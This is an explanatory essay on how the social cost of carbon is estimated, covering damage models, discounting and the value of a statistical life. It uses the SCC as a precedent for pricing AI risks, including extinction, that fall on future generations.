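# The social cost of carbon as a precedent for pricing AI harms to future generations

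## What is the social cost of carbon, and why apply it to AI?

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, from the year of its release until centuries later. Economists have published such estimates since at least the early 1990s, and governments in the United States, Canada and Germany have used them to judge regulations and investments. Many of the people whose losses the SCC includes have not been born yet. It is the most developed method any government has for pricing harm to future generations, so it is the obvious precedent for pricing the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do to them.

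### Externalities and corrective charges

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and aren't compensated. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an International Monetary Fund explainer, gives the example of a homeowner near a smokestack. The factory's owner weighs wages, fuel and sales but not the homeowner's losses, because the factory doesn't pay for them. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. A plainer name is a corrective charge, meaning a tax or price equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others.

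Suppose a paint factory can make five batches a day. The first earns a profit of $100, and the next four earn $70, $40, $20 and $5, because the customers willing to pay most buy first. Each batch also drops soot that costs the neighbours $30 in cleaning and medicine. If the factory doesn't have to pay for this damage, it makes all five batches. The last two earn the owner $25 but cost the neighbours $60, leaving the town $35 poorer. If the town charges the factory $30 a batch, the third batch still earns $10 but the fourth would lose $10, so the owner stops at three.

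Some soot still falls, because the paint from each remaining batch is worth more than the $30 of damage it causes. The result also depends on the town knowing that the damage is $30 a batch. A charge of $3 would have left all five batches running, while a charge of $80 would have cut production to one and lost $50 of net benefit from the other two. The neighbours receive none of the revenue unless the town passes it on.

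The neighbours could also have paid the owner to drop the last two batches, and any payment between $25 and $60 would have left both sides better off. The economist Ronald Coase made this kind of bargain famous in 1960. Such bargains need clear property rights, cheap negotiation and no hidden information, as Helbling explains, and greenhouse gases meet none of these conditions. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and billions of people would have to negotiate, including the people of 2150, who cannot take part.

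### What the figure measures and who uses it

For carbon, somebody has to work out the equivalent of the $30. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) defines the SCC as the money value of the net harm to society from emitting a metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. In principle, this includes all effects on crops, health, flooded property, energy use, conflict, migration, ecosystems and anything else, with any benefits of warming subtracted from the losses. In practice, EPA could model only some of these effects and the rest count as zero, so it considers its figure a probable underestimate. Its central value is $190 for a metric ton emitted in 2020, rising to $310 for one emitted in 2050, both in 2020 dollars.

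Analysts mostly use the social cost of carbon in benefit-cost analysis, where an agency compares the gains from a proposed rule or purchase with its costs, rather than as a tax rate. *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Prest 2026), written for the research institute Resources for the Future, gives the example of a state agency choosing among three versions of a facility upgrade. Option A costs $400 and emits two tonnes, option B costs $500 and emits one, and option C costs $800 and emits none. A is the cheapest on conventional costs. When each tonne is priced at $190, A comes to $780, B to $690 and C stays at $800, so the agency should pick B, even though nobody has paid a carbon tax.

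By Prest's count, federal agencies have used the SCC in analyzing more than 150 proposed and final rules, and at least 15 states have applied it in some form. The states still use it, although the federal government withdrew the 2023 estimates in March 2025.

Less often, the SCC is used to set payments or charges. *Social Cost of Carbon 101* (Rennert, Kingdon and Prest, 2019) reports that New York and Illinois base the value of their zero-emission credits on it. Several carbon tax bills in Congress used earlier SCC estimates as approximate starting rates, and the charge on methane from oil and gas in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 came close to an estimate of methane's social cost. Prest warns that the SCC attracts more controversy when it determines what one party owes another than when it only informs a decision. A government could adopt an official value for some AI harm and use it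 to compare safety rules without taxing developers, though people tend to conflate valuing a harm with taxing it.

### Three tools inside the figure

Economists estimate the dollar value of the harm from a tonne of emissions with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, emissions, the climate and damages. They run it once as a baseline and again with a small extra amount of emissions. The difference in damage between the runs, divided by the extra tonnes, gives the harm per tonne. Because many inputs are uncertain, they repeat this thousands of times with different values and usually average the results. The best-known older models are DICE, PAGE and FUND, whose results the US government averaged for its first official estimates.

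Some of the damage consists of deaths. To value these, analysts need the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the sum people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Alan Krupnick, an economist quoted in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, calls it "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit." It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The VSL also assumes that each person is considering their own death in a world that otherwise carries on, an assumption that causes no problem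 for air pollution but is much less safe for extinction.

The remaining tool is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts scale down a future dollar of benefit or harm to compare it with a dollar today. Over a century, small differences in the rate lead to large differences in present value. Damage of $1 million a hundred years from now counts as about $226,000 today at a constant 1.5 percent, $138,000 at 2 percent and $85,000 at 2.5 percent. According to Rennert and colleagues, the choice of rate can reflect both empirical evidence and value judgements, which is why people argue about it so much.

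EPA published its SCC at all three of these near-term rates, and putting each value into Prest's example shows how much hangs on them.

| Option | Conventional cost | Emissions | Total at 2.5% ($120 a tonne) | Total at 2% ($190 a tonne) | Total at 1.5% ($340 a tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 2 tonnes | $640 | $780 | $1,080 |
| B | $500 | 1 tonne | $620 | $690 | $840 |
| C | $800 | none | $800 | $800 | $800 |

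The agency buys B at a discount rate of 2.5 or 2 percent, but at 1.5 percent it buys C, the emission-free option, even though the equipment and the climate are the same.

### From emitters to AI developers

A power company that burns coal collects the revenue, while the warming it causes affects everyone, including people who will live long after the plant has closed. Similarly, a company that releases a powerful AI system collects the revenue, but if the system does great harm, most of it may fall on people who never bought the product and had no say in its release. People not yet born are the extreme case for both industries, because they can't bargain or vote.

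Unlike a smokestack owner, who can live upwind of the pollution, an AI developer who causes human extinction dies with everyone else. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that this is not enough incentive to be careful. The personal downside of taking such a risk can be small compared with the personal benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future. Coordination problems weaken the incentive further, because a developer who expects a rival to go ahead anyway gains little safety by holding back.

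Suppose a developer believes that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. As a rough calculation, at a VSL of $10 million, the risk to the developer's own life is worth $10,000, which a modest bonus would cover. The same $10,000 for each of the other eight billion people alive comes to $80 trillion, not counting later generations. I would not rely on the $80 trillion figure, and neither should a regulator, because it applies a value meant for small personal risks to the whole world dying at once. But the externality does not depend on the exact sum, because almost any correction would leave the private cost a tiny fraction of the total.

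### Extinction and gradual harm

The word "harm" here covers both extinction and gradual harm. Extinction leaves no survivors to bear, share or repair the damage. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) classes it as an existential risk, one of those that "threaten the entire future of humanity", and argues that on many theories of value even a fairly small reduction in such risk has enormous expected value. Gradual harm builds up while life goes on, and survivors bear it unequally. A translator loses her trade, or a household near a data centre pays more for electricity, while shareholders and customers elsewhere gain. Some disasters fit neither description well. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would hardly be gradual, but it would leave people to rebuild, so for pricing purposes it belongs with the harms that leave survivors.

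The distinction between gradual AI harm and extinction matters because a benefit-cost test relies on the possibility of compensation. As EPA explains, a policy passes when total benefits exceed total costs, since the winners could then in principle compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. The test does not require them to do so, and it ignores who gains and who loses. This omission is the test's main weakness for gradual AI harm, because society may gain overall while the translator receives no compensation. Extinction poses a deeper problem because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

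### The case for taxing AI

Proposals to price AI activity have already reached legislatures. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), the fullest survey of these proposals, describes a tax on data-centre electricity that Virginia lawmakers have approved and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to seed a public wealth fund. It also notes a practical advantage of taxes in the United States, where Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other regulation needs a supermajority to overcome a filibuster.

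Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI. A tax can correct harmful activity by making developers pay for the harm, redistribute gains to the people AI leaves worse off, and fund the public bodies that oversee the industry. Only the corrective purpose needs anything like an SCC, because a corrective charge has to match the harm from one more unit of the activity, like the $30 on each batch of paint. A tax that funds oversight just has to raise enough money to run it.

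Their list of externalities includes catastrophic risks such as loss of control over AI systems and severe misuse, for example to develop bioweapons. They argue that private firms capture the gains from frontier development while the risk spreads across society and "future generations", and that firms don't account for this cost when they make decisions about scaling and release. They add that the danger imposes costs through fear, and through society's response to fear, even if no catastrophe comes. These latter costs, at least, fall on living people, and an economist could try to measure them with ordinary methods.

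Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe "inherently speculative", and they suggest a tax on excess profits to address the risks of large models. They acknowledge that this tax would not price particular harms at the margin. It would take money from the firms that profit most, whether their models were safe or dangerous, and so give them little reason to build safer ones. They also worry that firms may treat a tax as a fee for continuing as before, which is especially troubling where the damage is irreversible. They show that catastrophic AI risk has the structure of an externality, but they do not provide the estimate of harm needed to set a corrective charge.

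Other proposals are based on quantities that are easier to count. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists possible taxes on data-centre electricity, carbon emissions from AI, the number of computing operations a company uses, and tokens (the small units of text that AI models process). The aim is to discourage waste. An electricity tax would charge the same for a kilowatt-hour used in a dangerous experiment as for one used in a weather forecast, so it would track extinction risk only if the risk rose with electricity use.

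In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh suggested that economists neglect human extinction because their standard tools suit marginal changes and risks that can be priced. He still defended cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss. Whether that defence holds depends on the details of the method. The carbon calculation starts with a measurable tonne of emissions, estimates the warming and damage it causes, and converts that damage into today's dollars. Which of those steps have a counterpart for AI?

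## How do models turn a tonne of carbon dioxide into dollars?

Economists compare two model runs, one with extra carbon dioxide emissions, because nobody can trace a particular death or flood to a particular tonne. In its 2023 calculation, EPA projected the economy and its emissions, modeled the climate, converted warming into losses and discounted those losses to the year of the emission.

### Two futures and a subtraction

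The projections of population, income and emissions run to 2300. EPA took them from Resources for the Future, whose researchers combined statistical models with expert judgement. For population, they extended the United Nations' forecasting method by two centuries and showed the results to ten demographers. The demographers thought the range for world fertility in 2300, 1.66 to 2.23 children per woman, was too narrow and recommended a lower bound of 1.20. Such assumptions affect the final figure because a larger or richer population emits more and would pay more to avoid damage.

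A simplified climate model called FaIR then converts emissions into greenhouse gas concentrations, and concentrations into global temperature. Other models estimate sea level rise. A damage function converts these physical changes into losses of life, output or welfare. The dollar value of a loss is the amount the people who suffer it would pay to avoid it.

The second run adds a pulse of emissions in one year. Suppose the pulse is one million tonnes, released in 2030, and causes damage in only three later years. The damage figures here are invented.

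| Year | Damage without the pulse | Damage with the pulse | Extra damage per tonne | Value in 2030 at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | $1,000.00 billion | $1,000.03 billion | $30 | $20 |
| 2100 | $5,000.00 billion | $5,000.20 billion | $200 | $50 |
| 2200 | $12,000.00 billion | $12,000.90 billion | $900 | $31 |

The social cost of carbon in this example is $101, the sum of the last column. Four-fifths of the undiscounted harm happens in 2200, but that year accounts for less than a third of the $101. The trillions in the second column cancel out in the subtraction, so a model could be wrong about the total damage from climate change and still give the right social cost of carbon, if it was right about how much damage a little more warming adds.

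In actual model runs, a tonne of carbon dioxide causes damage every year. With one of EPA's damage modules, the discounted annual harm from a tonne emitted in 2022 rises quickly until 2050, peaks around 2070 and then declines through 2300.

### The formula

EPA writes the whole calculation as one expression:

SCC = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) · u′(cₜ) · MDₜ dt ] ÷ u′(c₀)

MDₜ is the marginal damage, the harm in dollars that one more tonne causes t years after its release. The term u′(cₜ) is the marginal utility of consumption, the well-being that one more dollar adds for a person who consumes cₜ a year. Multiplying the two turns a loss of money into a loss of welfare. The factor e^(−ρt) shrinks later losses at the rate ρ, the pure rate of time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. The integral adds up these losses from the year of the emission to the final year, T, which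 is 2300 here. E is the average over many possible futures. Dividing by u′(c₀), the marginal utility of a dollar in the year of the emission, converts welfare back into money.

To use the formula, an analyst has to specify how fast the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. EPA assumes u′(c) equals c^(−η), where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With u′(c) in this form, the formula becomes ordinary discounting at a rate of ρ plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. EPA's central case sets ρ at 0.20 percent and η at 1.24, values chosen to match market interest rates.

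The formula also accounts for uncertainty about future income, which raises the SCC because damage hurts much more if people turn out to be poor. With ρ set to zero and η to 1 for simplicity, the $200 of damage in 2100 from the table counts as $50 if people then consume four times as much as people in 2030. If they are instead equally likely to consume twice or six times as much, the average is still four times, but the $200 counts as $100 in the poorer world and $33 in the richer one, which averages $67. The extra $17 comes from what EPA calls the precautionary term.

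A second adjustment, the insurance term, depends on whether the damage is greater in the poorer or the richer of these worlds. If the damage is $100 in the poorer world and $300 in the richer one, it still averages $200, but its value drops back to $50 because the larger loss falls on richer people, who can more easily afford it. If the two damages are swapped, the value rises to $83, and cutting emissions works like an insurance policy that pays out when people most need the money.

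In symbols, the precautionary term is ½ · u‴(E[c]) · E[MD] · Var(c) and the insurance term is Cov(u′(c), MD), each discounted like the rest. EPA uses this breakdown only to explain its figure, since averaging over many simulated futures already includes both effects. EPA also acknowledges the weakness of using one number, η, to describe both how people trade present against future consumption and how much they dislike risk. Its values of η lie between 1.02 and 1.42, while some studies of risk aversion suggest 2 to 10, so the SCC probably gives too little weight to risk.

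### Where the damage estimates come from

The older models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, date from the early 1990s or just before. William Nordhaus first presented DICE in 1990, Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991 for European decision-makers, and Richard Tol built FUND to study international transfers of capital. DICE calculated damage with one aggregate curve, while FUND added up 14 categories of damage, region by region. PAGE included the possibility of a "discontinuity", such as the rapid melting of the Greenland ice sheet, once warming passed a threshold between 2 and 4 °C. By 2023 all three lagged behind the research on climate damage, and EPA replaced them with three separate damage modules.

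The Climate Impact Lab, a consortium of US universities and a research firm, developed the Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model (DSCIM), which divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions. The lab estimated the effect of temperature on deaths using records from 40 countries, which hold 38 percent of the world's population. It compared death rates in the same place in hotter and cooler years, and measured how the effect differed between hot and cool places and between rich and poor ones. These comparisons let the lab account for adaptation, such as the spread of air conditioning as incomes rise. The lab also estimated the effects of climate change on energy use, working hours, six staple crops and coasts.

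GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator from Resources for the Future, covers 184 countries and four kinds of damage: deaths, energy, crops and coasts. It draws more on published research. For example, its developers estimated crop damage by feeding 1,010 results from 55 studies into a model of world trade. EPA's remaining module is a 2017 meta-analysis by economists Howard and Sterner, who fitted a single curve to 20 earlier studies of total damage. EPA chose the version of their curve that gives the lowest SCC. It also declined to include the extra 25 percent that other modellers often add for missing damages.

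For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, the modules give these results in 2020 dollars:

| Damage per tonne | DSCIM | GIVE | Howard and Sterner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 | not separated |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 | not separated |
| Working hours | $47 | not included | not separated |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 | not separated |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 | not separated |
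| Reported total | $233 | $219 | $238 |

The totals are within 9 percent of each other and average $230, but the rows differ much more. GIVE's agricultural damage is about 25 times DSCIM's, while DSCIM has much more damage to health and includes working hours, which GIVE leaves out. Roughly, adding up the lower available figure in every row gives $153, and adding up the higher gives $342, so the totals agree this closely partly by luck. Part of the gap in agriculture may come from the treatment of adaptation, since DSCIM's developers multiply their crop losses by 0.45 to allow for trade and for farmers switching crops.

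Each total is the average of 10,000 runs. For each run, a computer randomly draws population, economic growth, emissions, the climate's response and the strength of some damages from probability distributions. A few runs produce very high damages, which raise the average. Three modules and three discount rates give nine distributions of results for each gas and year of emission. The runs can't reflect uncertainty that nobody has quantified. For example, neither DSCIM nor GIVE varies the strength of its coastal damages.

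### Missing damages and tipping points

EPA publishes a list of what its figure omits. The health estimates include deaths from heat, cold and rising seas but not from storms, wildfires or infectious disease. Most effects of changing rainfall are missing, as are conflict, migration, species loss and ocean acidification. The modules also don't account for interactions, such as farms and power stations competing for scarce water. The coastal estimates assume that planners foresee the sea level perfectly and always choose the cheapest defence. These gaps are the main reason EPA says its figure is probably an underestimate, though filling some of them would not raise the SCC.

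Adding one missing kind of damage can change the figure a lot. In January 2026, researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography published an estimate that includes harm to the ocean. According to Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026), this added $46.20 a tonne and brought the total to $97.20, an increase of 91 percent. The economist James Rising, quoted in van Deelen's *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles* (2026), found the work convincing and its economic steps reasonable. But the percentage depends heavily on the low starting figure of $51. The same $46 would raise EPA's $230 by only a fifth.

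Tipping points are harder to include. These are thresholds beyond which a small further change pushes part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or a rainforest, into a different state. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers that modelled the economic effects of at least one tipping point, but only 21 had a realistic physical basis. They rebuilt eight tipping points from this literature in one model and ran it 10,000 times. Including the tipping points raised the average SCC by 24.5 percent, from $52.03 to $64.80.

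More than half of that increase comes from methane escaping from frozen deposits under the sea, which adds 13.1 percent when modelled alone. Carbon from thawing permafrost adds 8.4 percent, and the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets add 2.9 and 1.8 percent. A slowdown of the Atlantic circulation lowers the SCC by 1.4 percent, because it spares some countries from harmful warming. The dieback of the Amazon rainforest adds 0.1 percent, but this figure covers only the carbon the forest would release, because the literature had no estimates of the other costs.

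The increase could also be much larger than a quarter. When Dietz and colleagues varied all their assumptions together, the average increase was 42.8 percent, and tipping points at least doubled the SCC in about a tenth of the runs. In a later reply to critics, they called their estimate a "probable lower bound". Adding 24.5 percent to EPA's $230 would still be a mistake, because FaIR already reflects some of these processes, including the loss of Arctic sea ice and the slowdown of the Atlantic circulation.

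### Estimates from temperature and GDP

DSCIM and GIVE add up damages one kind at a time, so they leave out any kind that nobody has yet studied. Another method compares countries' economic output in hotter and cooler years and projects the relationship forward. This method doesn't need a list of sectors, because gross domestic product (GDP) already includes every good and service with a price. But GDP leaves out the value of lives and ecosystems, which is one reason the National Academies advised against using this method for the SCC.

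The results depend heavily on whether an economy recovers from a hot year. If warming lowers each year's output by 1 percent and has no other effect, the economy of 2100 is 1 percent smaller than it would have been. If warming instead lowers annual growth by a fifth of a percentage point for 70 years, the economy ends up about 13 percent smaller, and the gap keeps widening. Dietz and colleagues found that their SCC rose to thousands of dollars a tonne when they assumed that all damage affects growth and that the economy never recovers any of the loss.

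Recent studies mostly fall in between, finding effects that last for years and then fade. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading studies using the same projections of population, income and climate. Most of these researchers work at EPA but write in their own names. Among the studies that find lasting but not permanent effects, the projected loss of US GDP by 2100 narrowed to between 0.4 and 3.4 percent. This gives an SCC of $10 to $65 for a tonne emitted in 2030, at a near-term discount rate of 2 percent.

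That range counts only losses to the United States, so it doesn't conflict with EPA's global $230. The GDP-based estimates are larger than the US market losses in the bottom-up models, which suggests that the lists of damages in those models miss some market damage. The GDP method also leaves out some damage. Kopits and colleagues added part of it, deaths from heat and from wildfire smoke, which raised the range to between $46 and $99. At the low end, these deaths account for more of the total than all the market losses combined.

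The method can also go badly wrong. In April 2024 *Nature* published a study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which used data from about 1,600 regions over four decades. It estimated that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. Critics then discovered that faulty data from Uzbekistan for 1995 to 1999 had skewed the results. *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025) reports that without Uzbekistan the projected loss of world output in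 2100 fell from 62 to 23 percent.

The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, took responsibility for the error and said they would submit a new version (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). In their revised analysis, damage up to the middle of the century still costs more than cutting emissions would. But five years of data from one country should not be able to move a global forecast by 39 percentage points, and this is a good reason not to rely on any single study of this kind.

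Other recent work points to high damages. Tol (2025), who built FUND, used a large database of published results in *Meta-emulation* to estimate how the SCC depends on its assumptions. SCC studies make different assumptions about damage, discounting and risk from those in the specialist research on each subject. After correcting for this, Tol found a higher SCC than the literature reports. A study by Burke and colleagues in *Nature* in March 2026 estimated that US emissions had done $10.2 trillion of damage, about 30 percent of it inside the United States, according to *$10 Trillion in Carbon Cost*. Sukhoi (2026) reports in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the study also estimated that a tonne emitted in 1990 will do about ten times as much damage by 2100 as it had done by 2020.

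### Are the damage functions made up?

The most quoted criticism of these models comes from the MIT economist Robert Pindyck. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), which discusses DICE, PAGE and FUND, he called the damage functions in most such models "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". Climate scientists have evidence about how temperature responds to carbon dioxide, but no economic theory describes how output responds to temperature, so modellers pick a convenient equation and adjust it until the losses look sensible.

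Pindyck also found the evidence for the DICE curve to be circular. Nordhaus had supported it with a statement from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 4 °C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of GDP, but the panel had taken that range from its own survey of models like DICE.

Such a curve may do little harm at 2 or 3 °C, where most modellers expect small losses, but it causes trouble at higher temperatures. In DICE, warming of T degrees multiplies GDP by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), where the modeller chooses π₁ and π₂. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), which calls the damage function "the most contested object" in the field, puts the loss from Nordhaus's curve at roughly 2 percent at 3 °C. If π₁ is zero and π₂ is set to match that loss, the loss at 6 °C is about 8 percent. If T² is replaced with T⁵ and the curve is fitted to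 the same point, the loss at 6 °C is about 40 percent. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point at 2 °C, so experience of mild warming would hardly help anyone choose between them.

Even 20 °C of warming reduces output by only 48 percent in the squared version. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) similarly argues that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse at any level of damage. It also criticises economists for assuming that warming won't affect indoor industries.

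Running a model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs doesn't solve this problem. Pindyck, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), points out that random draws help when an analyst knows the right equation but not the numbers in it. Here, economists don't know the equation. Pindyck would rather see a simple test of how the answer changes with a few key assumptions.

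Defenders of the models have responded to the criticisms about evidence and catastrophes. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* argues that the equations are simple but transparent, and that they incorporate detailed studies of particular sectors, which Pindyck himself endorses. It also argues that the charge of ignoring catastrophe is not strictly correct, and PAGE's discontinuity supports this. EPA presents DSCIM as a direct response to the criticism, because its developers estimated each damage function from data. EPA also notes that Pindyck has consistently supported updating the official figures rather than abandoning them.

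On moderate warming, the defenders now have the stronger case. It is unfair to call a mortality estimate "made up" when it is based on decades of death records from 40 countries. Pindyck objected that such studies cover short periods and small changes in temperature, but DSCIM partly addresses this by comparing hot places with cool ones. His criticism still holds for extreme warming, because a significant share of EPA's simulated futures pass 4 °C before 2300 and no country has records from a world that hot. Howard and Sterner estimated a separate effect for catastrophes from five older studies with no firm empirical basis, but EPA left it out.

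For catastrophes, Pindyck proposed doing without the models. Economists and climate scientists would agree on a plausible range of disasters and their probabilities, measuring each disaster as a percentage loss of the world's productive capital. They could then calculate what it would be worth to prevent these disasters or make them less likely. He compared this with the Cold War, when analysts had no data on nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union but still had to judge the value of arms control. He also saw a case for introducing a carbon tax without waiting for better knowledge. It would be set at the official value of the time, $21 or $33 a tonne, and governments could raise or lower it as they learned more.

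## How are the deaths of future people priced?

Deaths from heat and cold are the largest item in both of the damage modules that EPA can break down by category. For a tonne emitted in 2030, they make up about three-quarters of DSCIM's total and nearly half of GIVE's. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) puts mortality's share of total damages much lower in older models, at about 3 percent in FUND and less than 5 percent in the 2016 version of DICE. The social cost of carbon now depends heavily on how many people a warmer climate will kill and on the dollar value an analyst gives each death.

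### From hot days to excess deaths

An excess death is one that happens earlier than it would have without the extra emissions. DSCIM's estimates rest on a comparison of hotter and cooler years by Carleton, Nath and colleagues (2022) in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*. They measured how death rates respond to temperature separately for each age group, and let that response change over time with a region's climate and income. A region that is cool and poor today may be warm and rich in 2080, and its response to heat changes accordingly.

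Nobody has a full record of what people spend on adapting to heat. Carleton and colleagues inferred the cost by assuming that people keep buying protection until the last dollar spent buys only a dollar's worth of safety. If a region becomes less sensitive to heat as it warms, the size of that improvement indicates roughly what its residents paid for it. The method also assumes that people know the danger and can afford to act on it, which is unlikely for a household without electricity.

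Under a high-emissions scenario, emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes an estimated $36.60 of mortality-related damage, with an interquartile range of −$7.80 to $73.00. Places that are cold today benefit, while hot, poor places suffer large losses. Because the bottom of the range is below zero, there is at least a one in four chance that the gains outweigh the losses.

DSCIM's death records cover 40 countries but not India, whose data lacked ages at death. The researchers used the Indian data to check their method and found its predictions for India conservative. GIVE's developers pooled 33 health studies into estimates for nine regions and applied them to each country's projected death rate. Most of those studies came from North America, Europe and East Asia, so both modules extrapolate to many of the hot, poor places where the damage is likely to be worst. Deaths account for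 $90 of the $185 total for a tonne emitted in 2020 in the paper that presented GIVE, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022).

### Deaths per tonne

Bressler proposed reporting the deaths themselves, before anyone converts them into money. The "mortality cost of carbon" is the number of people that one more tonne, emitted in 2020, is expected to kill by 2100:

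MCC = Σₜ δ′(Tₜ) · (∂Tₜ/∂E) · Lₜdₜ

Here δ(T) is the percentage rise in the world's death rate at T degrees of warming, and its slope, δ′, is how fast that percentage grows with warming. The next term is the extra warming in year t from one more tonne. Lₜ is the world's population and dₜ is its death rate without climate change, so their product is the number of people who would have died that year anyway.

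The result is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what 3.5 average Americans or 146 average Nigerians emit in their lifetimes. Deaths rise faster as the world warms, so most of them come late in the century. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 causes 226 deaths in total, with about 5 between 2046 and 2050 and about 40 between 2096 and 2100.

These figures assume the world warms by 4.1 °C by 2100. If governments hold warming to 2.4 °C, it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause one death. The hotter scenario now looks pessimistic, since carbon dioxide emissions fall to about 40 percent of today's level by 2100 in the median projection from Rennert and colleagues. In Bressler's low estimate, an extra tonne saves lives. Bressler's study is also not fully independent of DSCIM, because it based the curve partly on a 2019 version of the work by Carleton and colleagues.

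Counting deaths this way requires neither a discount rate nor a VSL. But it gives the death of a frail 90-year-old a few months early the same weight as the death of a child, and it leaves out all deaths after 2100.

To get a social cost of carbon, Bressler still had to put a price on lost life. In the main estimate, a year of life is worth four times the world's average consumption per person, which was just under $12,000 in 2020. This raises the SCC in DICE from $37 to $258, with a range of −$69 to $545 depending on how deadly warming turns out to be. For the same number of deaths, the SCC is $135 if a year of life is worth one year's consumption and $789 if it is worth sixteen.

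### Projecting a VSL to 2100

Nobody can ask the people of 2100 what they would pay for a safer life. Analysts therefore take a VSL from the United States, where economists have done the most studies, and scale it by income:

VSL(country, year) = US VSL × (income per person in that country and year ÷ US income per person today)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If ε is 1, rich and poor people would give up the same share of their income for the same cut in risk. EPA starts from its usual value of $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, which becomes $10.05 million in 2020 dollars after adjustment for inflation and income growth. EPA then extends this value to other countries using an elasticity of 1. DSCIM's developers normally also adjust the value for age, but EPA gives every death in a country the same value.

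Suppose the US VSL is $10 million, the elasticity is 1 and people in another country earn a tenth of what Americans earn, so that country's VSL is $1 million today. If incomes there grow by 2 percent a year for 80 years, its VSL rises to about $4.9 million. Discounting that sum at 2 percent a year brings it back to $1 million. Income growth cancels discounting, so a death there in 80 years counts as much as a death there today.

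Growth and discounting cancel exactly only because the two rates are equal. Under EPA's central discounting parameters, 2 percent growth implies a discount rate of 2.68 percent, and the same future death is valued at just under $600,000. That is still far more than the figure of about $120,000 produced by discounting today's $1 million VSL without growth.

*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) projects the VSL to 2100 for 182 countries. The project was led from the World Health Organization, but the estimates are interim and not its official method. The table gives their averages in millions of international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The last column discounts the 2100 values to 2024 at 2 percent.

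| Countries, by income | VSL in 2024 | VSL in 2100 | 2100 value, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.36 | 2.84 | 0.63 |
| Lower-middle | 1.55 | 7.47 | 1.66 |
| Upper-middle | 3.82 | 12.95 | 2.88 |
| High | 10.29 | 23.01 | 5.11 |

In high-income countries, a death in 2100 counts for half as much as a death now after discounting. In the poorest countries it counts for more than a death now, because incomes there are projected to grow so fast. The ratio between the values of a death in the richest and poorest groups falls from about 29 to 1 in 2024 to about 8 to 1 in 2100. This depends on poor countries growing as projected. If they stay poor, the formula gives their future deaths a lower value, even though poorer people would have less protection from the heat.

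The evidence for these values is thin in low- and middle-income countries, where it matters most. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) found only 26 VSL studies across the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years, and several had serious limitations. A newer meta-analysis, the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), puts the average at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in rich ones. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman) extrapolates to individual countries and gets a much wider range, from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

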